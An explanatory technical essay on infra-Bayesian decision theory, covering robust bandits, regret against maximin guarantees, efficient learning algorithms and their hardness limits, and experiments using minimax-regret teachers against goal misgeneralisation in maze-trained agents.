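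The test also ignores how long learning takes. Average regret in the 20-floor lock goes to zero, but only after far more than a million episodes. A designer needs bounds for finite horizons. Later work such as *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* seeks them for this setting.

### Expecting the worst of everything unmodelled

Matolcsi doubts that the maximin guarantee rules out enough foolish behaviour. In his example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but has no useful hypothesis about the rest of the world. It attributes everything else to Murphy, the infra-Bayesian name for nature. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, it has already done better than its hypothesis led it to expect, so the guarantee doesn't rule out touching the stove.

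Suppose unmodelled events can bring the agent between 0 and 10 reward a day, and touching the stove reduces its reward by 1. The agent can guarantee at most 0, by leaving the stove alone. If those events actually bring 5 a day, an agent that touches the stove every day still gets 4, well above the guarantee. The agent in the bit-guessing example could ignore every fourth bit for the same reason.

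One remedy is to add the hypothesis that unmodelled events bring at least 5 a day on average. The agent could then guarantee 5 by leaving the stove alone, and touching it every day would fall short of that by 1. But Matolcsi points out that the average must be taken over some period. If the period is a fixed number of days, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually refute the hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on the horizon, and the definition of learnability no longer works. An agent that allowed such hypotheses might also have to consider that stoves burn people for the first half of its life and then turn things to gold, which would take half its life to test.

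Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove in order to explore, much as early chemists did things that must have looked foolish. She argued that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already been burned many times, so good weather should not cancel what it had learned. Matolcsi's objection seems right about the guarantee, which permits the behaviour, but it doesn't show that any particular algorithm would behave that way.

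Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude touching the stove. She suggested requiring the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when the true hypothesis includes a little noise. She soon withdrew the suggestion, because two hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can both be true even though no policy is optimal for both.

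## Regret measured against the best guarantee

An agent can apply Wald's maximin rule within each hypothesis and Savage's minimax regret rule across hypotheses. Each hypothesis limits what nature can do but leaves it some freedom. The maximin value of a hypothesis is the best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis was true. Regret is the shortfall from the value of the true hypothesis.

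Kosoy studied this regret against the worst-case value in bandits where each arm has a credal set instead of a single distribution, and called them imprecise bandits. Appel and Kosoy (2025) renamed them robust bandits in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*.

### The order of play

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the game round by round. Before play begins, nature picks a true hypothesis $h^*$ from a list $H$. The agent knows the list but not nature's pick. Each of the $T$ rounds then has three steps:

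1. The agent picks an arm $x_t$.
2. Nature picks a distribution from $h^*(x_t)$, the credal set of that arm under the true hypothesis.
3. The agent sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from this distribution and gets the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$.

The outcome can contain more than the reward. A shopkeeper who sets a price, for example, sees how many people came in as well as how much they spent. Nature may pick a different distribution every round, and its choice may depend on what the agent has done.

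The guarantee of an arm is the lowest average reward that any distribution in its credal set allows, and the value of a hypothesis is the guarantee of its best arm:

$$V_h=\max_x\ \min_{\mu\in h(x)}\ \mathbb E_\mu\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The regret is

$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)$$

As Kosoy notes, each round is a zero-sum game, and $V_{h^*}$ is its value. Regret can be negative, because the outcome may be better for the agent than the worst case.

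An agent that wants its largest regret to be as small as possible picks a policy that attains

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{h\in H}\Big[T\,V_h-\min_{\nu\in h}\mathbb E_{\pi,\nu}\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

where $\nu$ is any way for nature to play within the limits of $h$. If the list has only one hypothesis, $T\,V_h$ is a constant and the rule reduces to maximin. If every credal set contains a single distribution, nature has no choices left after the first, and the rule is ordinary minimax regret against the arm with the highest average.

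### Splitting or merging the hypotheses

Suppose a safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 every round. A second arm, B, has an average reward between 0.6 and 0.9 under one hypothesis and between 0.1 and 0.4 under another. Under the first hypothesis, the agent could guarantee an average of 0.6 by playing B, so if it never tries B, its regret is 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Under the second, it could guarantee only the safe arm's 0.5, so never trying B adds no regret.

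The agent must therefore learn which hypothesis holds. Suppose it plays B 300 times and keeps B only if the average reward is above 0.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance of a wrong decision is below 0.25 per cent, however nature varies the rewards within the range. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The regret is then at most about 130 under the second hypothesis, nearly all from the trials, and about 2 under the first.

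The designer could also write one credal set instead of two, merging the ranges into a single hypothesis that puts B's average anywhere in [0.1, 0.9]. The best guarantee is then 0.5, so never trying B incurs no regret, while each trial may add 0.4. With only this change, the agent has no reason to explore, just as under plain maximin.

The agent therefore has to explore more or less depending on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. Suppose B in fact yields an average reward of 0.85 in every round.

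| Hypotheses about B's average | Value of the true hypothesis | Regret per round from never trying B |
|---|---|---|
| One range, 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two ranges, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Eight ranges, each 0.1 wide | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A separate hypothesis for each number | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The last row is the regret of an ordinary bandit. Narrow hypotheses give a more demanding benchmark, but they are more likely to be false. If B's average varies between 0.6 and 0.9, none of the eight narrow ranges contains it throughout, so a guarantee that assumes one of them does will not apply. The designer can keep the wide ranges on the list with the narrow ones, so that the agent still has a guarantee if the narrow ones fail.

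A prior over the separate hypotheses also makes the agent explore, as long as it gives enough weight to the ones under which B is good.

### Learning with a few arms

With a finite number of arms, an agent can always learn which guarantee is available. In infra-Bayesianism, an infra-bandit is a hypothesis that gives each arm a credal set. Every class of infra-bandits is learnable, meaning that a single method brings the average regret to zero under each hypothesis in the class.

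The agent plays the arm with the best average reward so far and tries the others in scheduled trials that become rarer but never stop. Let $x^*$ be the arm with the best guarantee under the true hypothesis. Each pull of $x^*$ yields at least $V_{h^*}$ in expectation, whatever nature does, so after enough pulls its average is at least about $V_{h^*}$. Outside the scheduled trials, the agent plays another arm only while that arm's average is at least as high, so it leaves an arm whose rewards fall too far. The rewards from each arm therefore average at least about $V_{h^*}$, apart from losses in the scheduled trials, which become a negligible share of the total.

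Nature can try to exploit this by making an arm look good at first. Suppose B pays 0.9 for 1,000 rounds and 0.1 from then on, while the safe arm pays 0.5. The agent stays with B for about 1,000 bad rounds, until B's average drops to 0.5. By then the early gains have offset the later losses, and the agent has earned about what the safe arm would have paid.

Kosoy and Pathak point out that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to adversarial ones, so EXP3 gives an explicit regret rate without using the hypotheses. The earlier bound of about 167 for two arms and 10,000 rounds holds against every fixed arm. Since $x^*$ is one of those arms, the bound also limits EXP3's regret against the guarantee.

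### What the weaker benchmark leaves out

Kosoy acknowledges that this notion of regret is weaker than the usual one. The best arm in hindsight may have done far better than its guarantee, and the agent isn't required to match that performance.

Suppose a driver picks one of two routes to work each morning. The main road always takes 30 minutes. The side road takes 20 minutes if a traffic light is green and 40 if it is red, and the driver's only hypothesis puts no limits on how often it is green. The best guarantee is 30 minutes, so a driver who always takes the main road has no regret measured against it, even if the light is green every morning. In that case, regret measured against the best route in hindsight grows by 10 minutes a day.

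Adding a second hypothesis, that the light is green on at least 80 per cent of mornings, changes this. If it holds, the side road guarantees an average of 24 minutes, and a driver who ignores the side road loses 6 minutes a day against that benchmark. The driver gets credit for exploiting a regularity only if it is on the list of hypotheses.

With two routes, there is little reason to accept the weaker benchmark, since EXP3 meets the stronger one. The weaker benchmark is more useful in problems with very many options. Kosoy and Pathak note that when an agent competes with the best of a class of policies and assumes nothing about the rewards, its regret grows with the square root of the size of the class. This makes the approach impractical for a large class, and it is easy to prove that no method works for infinite ones. Hypotheses can help because they connect the arms, so the agent can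 learn something about untried arms by trying another.

### Arms connected by equations

Suppose a shop sets a price $x$ between −1 and 1, where 0 is the usual price. Each day's outcome is a pair $(y_1,y_2)$ in a disc of radius 1, where $y_1$ is the effect of the price on profit and $y_2$ is the effect of the weather. The reward is $y_1+y_2$. Each hypothesis is an equation $y_1=\theta x$, where $\theta$ is a number the shop doesn't know. The equation constrains only average outcomes, and nature controls the weather.

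If $\theta=0.5$, the price $x=1$ gives $y_1=0.5$, and the worst weather the disc allows is $y_2=-0.87$, so the guarantee is about −0.37. At $x=0$ the guarantee is −1. There are infinitely many prices, but the shop only has to learn $\theta$ to know the guarantee of each.

For problems of this kind, Kosoy proposed an algorithm called IUCB, which extends the optimism of UCB from arms to hypotheses. The agent finds the hypothesis with the highest value among those that the data haven't ruled out, and plays the arm that is best under it. If the outcomes fit, the agent earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. If they don't, the agent discards the hypothesis and moves on to the next. The regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, and grows only logarithmically if the best arm beats every other arm by a fixed margin.

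The bound requires that the equations never come close to only touching the edge of the outcome set. In the shop, $\theta=1$ breaks this condition. At $x=1$ the equation gives $y_1=1$, which meets the disc at a single point, so only one outcome is possible and the guarantee is 1. If the shop underestimates $y_1$ by 0.02, it will calculate that the weather could be as bad as −0.20 and that the guarantee is 0.78. Here a small error in the equation causes a much larger one in the value, and the regret bounds grow accordingly.

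The form of the hypotheses also matters, and Kosoy warns that those stated as inequalities can have poor bounds. Suppose that arms are directions in a space of 100 dimensions, that $\theta$ is an unknown direction, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a hypothesis says that arm $x$ has an average reward of exactly $\theta\cdot x$ wherever that is positive, the agent can find $\theta$ in a modest number of trials. Suppose instead that the hypothesis says only that the average is *at least* $2\,\theta\cdot x-1$. The arm $x=\theta$ then guarantees a reward of 1, but every arm more than 60 degrees away from $\theta$ may give no reward. Fewer than one direction in ten million is closer than that. Until the agent tries one of those, it may see only zeros, much like the agent with the 20-floor lock.

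Appel and Kosoy give a general measure of how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. They call it the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient:

$$\min_p\ \max_\mu\ \Big\{\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[V_h-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\ :\ \mathbb E_{h\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to h(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

Here $\bar M$ is the agent's current estimate of what each action does, $f^{\bar M}(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ under that estimate, and $p$ is the agent's probability distribution over actions. The opponent puts weights $\mu$ on the hypotheses that sum to at most 1. The Hellinger distance $D_H$ measures how much the estimate differs from a hypothesis on the actions the agent takes. The coefficient is large if some hypothesis has a high value and the agent can't distinguish it from the estimate using those actions.

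In the split version of the earlier example, an agent that always plays the safe arm collects data that fit both hypotheses perfectly. One of them has a value of 0.6 and the agent earns 0.5, so the quantity in braces can reach 0.1. The agent can lower that quantity only by playing B some of the time. With the merged hypothesis, the coefficient is zero and the agent doesn't need to try B. Appel and Kosoy's setting includes linear robust bandits and decision processes with a small number of states, but they don't address computation time.

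### A learner that works in blocks

*Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, a forum post about the IUCB work, describes that work as a toy-model test showing that infra-Bayesian learners don't need impossible amounts of data. The post adds that no efficient algorithm was known yet, probably because nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case in October 2026.

In this case, the arms form a ball, the outcomes form another ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The shop is a small example of this setting. The agent keeps a guess at the set of average outcomes possible for each arm and enlarges that set when nature does something new, rather than searching through hypotheses.

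To do this, it writes an arm and an outcome together as one vector $w=(1,x,y)$. The true equations confine the average of $w$ to a flat subspace, which the agent doesn't know. The agent approximates the part of the subspace it has seen by an ellipsoid, described by a matrix $V$ that starts as a tiny ball:

$$\{w:\ w^{\top}V^{-1}w\le1\}$$

The agent then plays in blocks of $n$ rounds and does the following in each:

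1. For every arm $x$, take the guessed outcomes to be those $y$ for which $(1,x,y)$ lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no guessed outcomes, choose it. Otherwise choose the arm whose worst guessed outcome gives the highest reward.
3. Play the chosen arm for the whole block and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it, by adding $\bar w\bar w^{\top}$ to $V$, where $\bar w$ is the averaged vector. Otherwise leave it alone.

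Suppose the shop uses this method with $\theta=0.5$, and the weather is good at first, with $y_2=0.5$. Every price starts with an empty set of guessed outcomes. The shop might try $x=0$, then $x=1$, then $x=-1$, for one block each. These three averages are enough to predict an outcome for every price between them. The highest predicted reward is 1.0, at $x=1$, so the shop chooses that price and earns 1.0 a day for as long as the good weather lasts.

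If nature then switches permanently to the worst weather, the block's average falls well outside the ellipsoid, and the shop enlarges the ellipsoid. The worst guessed reward at $x=1$ drops to about −0.37. At $x=-1$ it is now slightly higher, about −0.31, because the shop has seen only good weather at that price and has adjusted its guess there for only part of the change. The shop therefore tries $x=-1$ for one block. Bad weather there lowers the guess to about −1.37, and the shop returns to $x=1$ and stays there, which is the maximin choice under the true hypothesis.

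The choice in step 2 is cautious because the agent judges each arm by its worst outcome, but optimistic because it considers only outcomes that resemble what nature has already shown. The guessed set therefore tends to be too small, and the computed guarantee too high. The agent never learns about options that nature never uses, but it loses nothing by not knowing about them.

The regret bound comes from counting two types of block. In a block that leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, the average outcome was among those the agent had guessed, so the agent earned at least about what it expected, which was at least about $V_{h^*}$. The sampling error in an average of $n$ outcomes is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so such a block adds at most about $n\cdot1/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$ to the regret. There are at most $T/n$ of these blocks, so together they add at most about $T/\sqrt n$.

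A block that changes the ellipsoid may go as badly as possible and add regret of order $n$. But each change at least doubles the determinant of $V$, which can't grow without limit, so the number of changes is only of order $\log n$. Apart from logarithmic factors the total is

$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $n=T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of order 10,000.

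### Ending a block early

The block method wastes time when an arm turns out badly, because the agent keeps playing it to the end of the block even if the first few outcomes are far from anything it expected. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm removes this waste. Instead of ruling out every outcome beyond the ellipsoid, it scores each arm by

$$\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big],\qquad p(x,y)=w^{\top}V^{-1}w$$

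and plays the arm with the highest score. The penalty $p$ is small for outcomes like those the agent has seen and large for unfamiliar ones. A bad outcome that nature has already shown therefore lowers the score a lot, while one that it has never come close to showing hardly matters.

The agent recomputes its average $\bar y$ after every round of the block and ends the block as soon as $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ reaches 1, where $n$ now counts the rounds so far in the block. The more surprising the average, the sooner the block ends. Up to logarithmic factors, a block of $n$ rounds adds at most about $\lambda+n/\lambda$ to the regret, and there are about $\log T$ blocks. With $\lambda=\sqrt T$, the total is of order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 for a million rounds instead of 10,000.

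No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that bound is known to be the best possible. The authors proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved it to $\sqrt T$ from their notes.

These figures give the growth rate of regret but omit large constants. For the shop, which has a single price and a two-part outcome, the $\sqrt T$ bound with its constants included is larger at a million rounds than the most the shop could lose. The bound becomes informative only at much longer horizons, even though the worked example needed just five changes to the ellipsoid.

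Choosing the arm is the slow part of both algorithms, since it means finding the best of infinitely many worst cases. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard method in optimisation, to rewrite each worst case as a maximum, so the choice becomes a single maximisation over the arm and some extra variables. The problem isn't convex, so a computer can't reliably find the maximum by making small improvements, but the number of quadratic constraints stays fixed however many dimensions there are. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 that a computer can solve such problems to any accuracy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a power of the size of the problem.

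### Where the computation becomes hard

Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard. An efficient learner for the changed problem would give efficient algorithms, possibly randomised, for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The forum post's guess about the missing algorithm was therefore right for this setting but too optimistic for similar ones.

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Result |
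|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time, regret of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Simplex (mixtures of a few basic arms) | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time, by running EXP3 on the basic arms |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | The arm multiplies the outcome | NP-hard |

The cube shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a network of people, some pairs of whom are friends, and let an arm give each person $i$ a number $x_i$ between −1 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which the guarantee of an arm rises with

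$$\sum_{\text{friends }i,j}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

This sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1 and each pair of friends on opposite sides contributes 4. The best arm therefore splits the people into two groups with as many friendships as possible between the groups. Finding this split is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard. With 50 people, the cube has about $10^{15}$ corners.

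In this example, the agent couldn't find a nearly optimal arm even if it were told the true hypothesis. Learning is at least as hard as finding such an arm for a known hypothesis, because a good learner can be used to find one. A programmer can simulate the learner against nature's worst replies and take the arm it played in a randomly chosen round. If the learner's regret is low, it played an arm with nearly the best guarantee in most rounds.

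Learning can be hard even when planning is trivial. Kosoy and Pathak describe such a problem, in which each arm is a group of $k$ people and each hypothesis corresponds to one group being the true one. Under that hypothesis, everyone in the true group is friends with everyone else in it, and all other friendships are unconstrained. The reward is the share of pairs in the chosen group who are friends, so an agent that knows the true group only has to pick it.

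The agent sees the entire network after every round, and nature can show the same network each time. To earn the full reward, an agent that doesn't already know a group of $k$ people who are all friends with one another has to find one. This problem, called CLIQUE, is also NP-hard. After one round the agent has all the data it needs, but not enough time to search them.

The hardness results concern whole families of problems, so they don't rule out a fast learner for a particular network or cube. They also apply only to learners whose regret grows no faster than order $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha>0$. Without that requirement, an agent could put off an enormous computation until it had played so many rounds that the computation was short by comparison.

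## What experiments show

Until recently, no one had built an infra-Bayesian agent that runs on a computer. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed one for problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, such as small bandits. They compared it with Bayesian agents but not with an agent that uses minimax regret. The parameters of their experiments are simple enough to estimate what a minimax-regret agent would have done.

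### An agent that keeps its plans

The agent stores its beliefs as a list of evaluators, each of which is a probability distribution with a scale factor and an added constant. It scores a policy by the lowest value that any evaluator gives it. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the reward it would have expected from them to the constant, which stops it from breaking its plans.

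In the earlier example with the machine and the coloured light, an agent that reapplied maximin after seeing red took the sure 5 instead of playing as planned. The new agent also counts what it would have earned on green, which is 1.5 if red is the good colour and 4.5 if green is the good colour.

| Choice after red | Value if red is good | Value if green is good | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
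| Play | 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 | 6 |
| Take the 5 | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 | 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 | 4 |

It therefore plays, as planned.

As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single evaluator and ran it beside an ordinary Bayesian agent on four bandits, where the two always made the same choices. The researchers also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts \$10 in a closed box only if it predicts the agent will leave behind an open box containing \$1. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, always taking only the closed box averages $10\alpha$ dollars, and always taking both averages $11-10\alpha$ dollars. Taking only the closed box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it faced only one environment, where maximin and minimax regret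 give the same answer.

### Two arms with overlapping ranges

The next test was a two-armed bandit. In each round, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent doesn't know how nature picks these probabilities, which may change each round.

The infra-Bayesian agent always takes arm 2, even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards, because arm 2 guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and arm 1 guarantees only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched.

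Always taking arm 2 has a regret of at most 0.3 per round, reached when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. Always taking arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per round. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian who is certain that arm 1 is better. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the two ranges would also take arm 2.

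In a single round, a minimax-regret agent that takes arm 1 with probability $q$ has expected regret $0.3(1-q)$ in the environment worst for arm 2 and $0.5q$ in the one worst for arm 1. It minimises the larger of the two by choosing $q=0.375$, where both are 0.1875. If the agent can't randomise, it takes arm 2, as the maximin agent does. They agree because the ranges of possible reward probabilities for the two arms are equally wide. If arm 1's reward probability could be as high as 0.95, arm 2 could be worse than arm 1 by 0.55, and the minimax-regret agent that can't randomise would switch to arm 1, while the maximin agent would still take arm 2.

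Over many rounds, the regret a policy can guarantee depends on the comparator. If the comparator knows the probabilities in every round, no policy can guarantee a regret below 0.1875 per round. Nature can draw the pair (0.7, 0.4) with probability 5/8 and (0.3, 0.8) with probability 3/8 each round, so both arms average 0.55 and past rewards don't help the policy choose between them.

Regret against the best fixed arm is a more useful standard here. Suppose the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4 for 10,000 rounds. The maximin agent falls 3,000 rewards short of the best arm, while EXP3 falls at most about 167 short. If an adversary tries to trick EXP3 in the way Aryal and colleagues describe, EXP3 still averages at least 0.383 per round, compared with the maximin agent's guarantee of 0.4. Guarding against the trick completely therefore gains at most 0.017 per round and can lose 0.3.

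### The trap bandit

In the last experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of yielding −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1 per cent per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives a reward more often, but not to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian agents. The greedy agent takes the arm with the highest expected reward, while the Thompson sampling agent draws a possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were the true one.

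| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Chance it first gives to a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
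| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds corresponds to one pull. After a reward of 1, the agent avoids the arm, because the reward suggests that this is the arm that might be trapped. In mostly safe worlds, it avoids a harmless arm for the same reason in about 99 rounds out of 100, which adds 0.4 to its regret each time. The agent has merged "safe" and "risky" into one hypothesis, so it has no reason to find out which is true.

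The size of the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on the priors that Aryal and colleagues chose for the Bayesian agents. One arm averages 0.7 in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, while the other always averages 0.3. A greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which will therefore take the first arm only if it thinks the chance of a risky world is below 4 per cent. The misled agent started at 1 per cent, but if it had started at 50 per cent, it would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment shows how badly an agent can do with a confident and mistaken prior, but many less confident priors would have avoided the problem.

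### What minimax regret would do about the trap

Suppose a minimax-regret agent already knows which arm gives rewards more often but can detect the trap only by suffering a catastrophe. It can avoid that arm, or play it until the first catastrophe and then switch. In a risky world, an agent that plays the arm pulls it about 63 times on average in 100 rounds and has an expected regret of about 609. In a safe world, an agent that avoids the arm has a regret of 40.

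If the agent follows the second plan with probability $q$, its regret is $609q$ in a risky world and $40(1-q)$ in a safe one. The larger of the two is minimized at $q\approx0.06$, where both are about 37.5. The agent would avoid the higher-reward arm in about 94 per cent of runs, and its largest expected regret would be slightly below the maximin agent's 40. The two rules nearly agree because 100 rounds are too few to make up for one catastrophe.

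The two criteria no longer agree if the run lasts 10,000 rounds. An agent that leaves after the first catastrophe has an expected regret of about 960 in a risky world, while one that stays away has a regret of 4,000 in a safe world. The minimax-regret agent would now play the higher-reward arm with probability 0.81, which keeps its largest expected regret to about 774. A maximin agent would still stay away. The longer horizon helps because the agent can leave this trap after one loss, which it could not do with the one-way door.

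### Choosing tasks to train on

Researchers have tested the two rules more extensively in training reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, usually in simulation. In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher picks the simulated tasks, often mazes, for the agent in training, called the student. Here the criterion determines what experience the student gets, rather than whether it tries an unknown arm.

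Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, matched three kinds of teacher to three decision rules. A teacher that picks tasks at random corresponds to treating all tasks as equally probable. One that minimises the student's reward corresponds to maximin, and one that maximises the student's regret corresponds to minimax regret.

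The reward-minimising teacher can easily succeed by walling off the goal. Every policy earns zero in an unsolvable maze, so the student has nothing to learn there. A maximin agent was indifferent between all policies for the same reason in a bandit where possibly no arm ever gives a reward. A regret-maximising teacher gains nothing from an unsolvable maze, because even the best policy earns zero in it.

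Measuring regret requires knowing how well the best policy would do. In PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues estimated this by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the student. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's reward minus the student's. Since faster solutions get more reward, the teacher does best with the easiest maze that the student fails and the antagonist solves. As the student improves, the teacher has to make harder mazes.

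Dennis and colleagues also proved that if some policy can succeed on every solvable task, and success is clearly better than failure, minimax regret selects such a policy. For example, if success earns between 0.8 and 1 and failure earns between 0 and 0.1, a policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least 0.7 on that task, while a policy that solves every solvable task never has a regret above 0.2.

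The trained students then attempted mazes that people had designed. In one, called Labyrinth, students succeeded in 40 per cent of trials after training with PAIRED, 10 per cent after training with the reward-minimising teacher and none after training on random mazes. In a harder maze, the success rates were 18 per cent, zero and zero. Each rate comes from 50 trials, so 18 per cent is nine successes.

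An experiment with a simulated hopping robot had a similar result. The teacher could push on the robot's joints, and its strength rose over 300 rounds of training until it equalled the robot's own. At full strength, the reward-minimising teacher drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED kept the task feasible.

### When an agent learns the wrong goal

Since PAIRED, an early method, researchers have tested regret-based teachers on a different problem called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in most training tasks but not elsewhere. For example, a mouse that always finds cheese in the top-left corner of its maze may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

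*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when the tasks that would reveal the error are rare. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of them, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce such a mouse. If it later meets only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it may earn nothing.

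Minimax regret rules this out. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could have zero regret in every maze. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of that minimum therefore earns within 0.01 of the best reward in every maze, however rare that maze was in training. The proof assumes that the teacher can produce the revealing mazes and that the reward in them is correct. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the bound must also include the regret that no policy could avoid.

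The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With random training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner mazes unless about 10 per cent of them were revealing. About the same share was needed in mazes with keys and chests, where the wrong goal was to collect more keys than the mouse could use. In the third kind, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

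The regret-based teachers kept a collection of mazes with high estimated regret and trained the mouse on them. All of these teachers produced the right behaviour in the corner mazes at a share of 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. The best teacher also edited its mazes to make similar ones and used an exact calculation of the best possible reward. It worked in all three settings at every share above zero that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, including 1 in 100,000.

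In the dish mazes, random training was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The results were worse when the teacher had to estimate the best possible reward, which it did by taking the highest reward the mouse had ever earned in a maze. In the revealing key mazes, chests were scarce and the mouse rarely did well by chance, so the estimate was too low and the teacher calculated little regret where there was a lot. The teacher that edited mazes then did worse than random training, so the success of minimax regret depends on how accurately the teacher estimates the best possible reward.

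Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested maximin versions of the same teachers, which collected the mazes with the lowest reward. In the corner setting, about 80 per cent of the collected mazes were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary corner mazes. The students did badly even in mazes with the cheese in its usual place.

The researchers suspect that the students failed because they almost never earned a reward to learn from. Unsolvable mazes were probably a large part of the reason. The exact-regret teacher also favours mazes where the student currently earns nothing, but only solvable ones, and its students learned well. The best possible reward in a solvable cheese maze was always between about 0.88 and 1, so if the teacher could use only solvable mazes, the two criteria would nearly agree on the ideal policy.

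### Better estimates of regret

Later work has concentrated on estimates of regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that the usual estimates favour mazes that are too easy. One averages the student's better-than-expected results, which are rare in a hard maze. Another works only if the student has succeeded at least once.

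Their alternative estimates regret from drops in the student's expected reward. If the student expects a reward of 0.8 at one point in a maze and 0.2 a few steps later, a better policy could probably have earned 0.8, so the estimated regret is 0.6. They tested this in mazes where the student sometimes had to fetch a key to open a door. A teacher that replayed mazes with high estimated regret did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates, but with the new one it did better than every existing method they tried.

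The new estimate can be too high when the student overestimates how well it can do in an unsolvable maze. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any maze the student has never solved. This also excludes solvable mazes that the student cannot solve yet, where the true regret may be highest. In larger mazes, they got the best results from a teacher that builds each maze while the student explores it, though training took about four times as long.

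Other ways of measuring regret have their own drawbacks. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PAIRED's antagonist can lack a learning signal, which makes its regret estimate poor. A method called FARR trains a new best policy for every task it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation when each policy needs long training.

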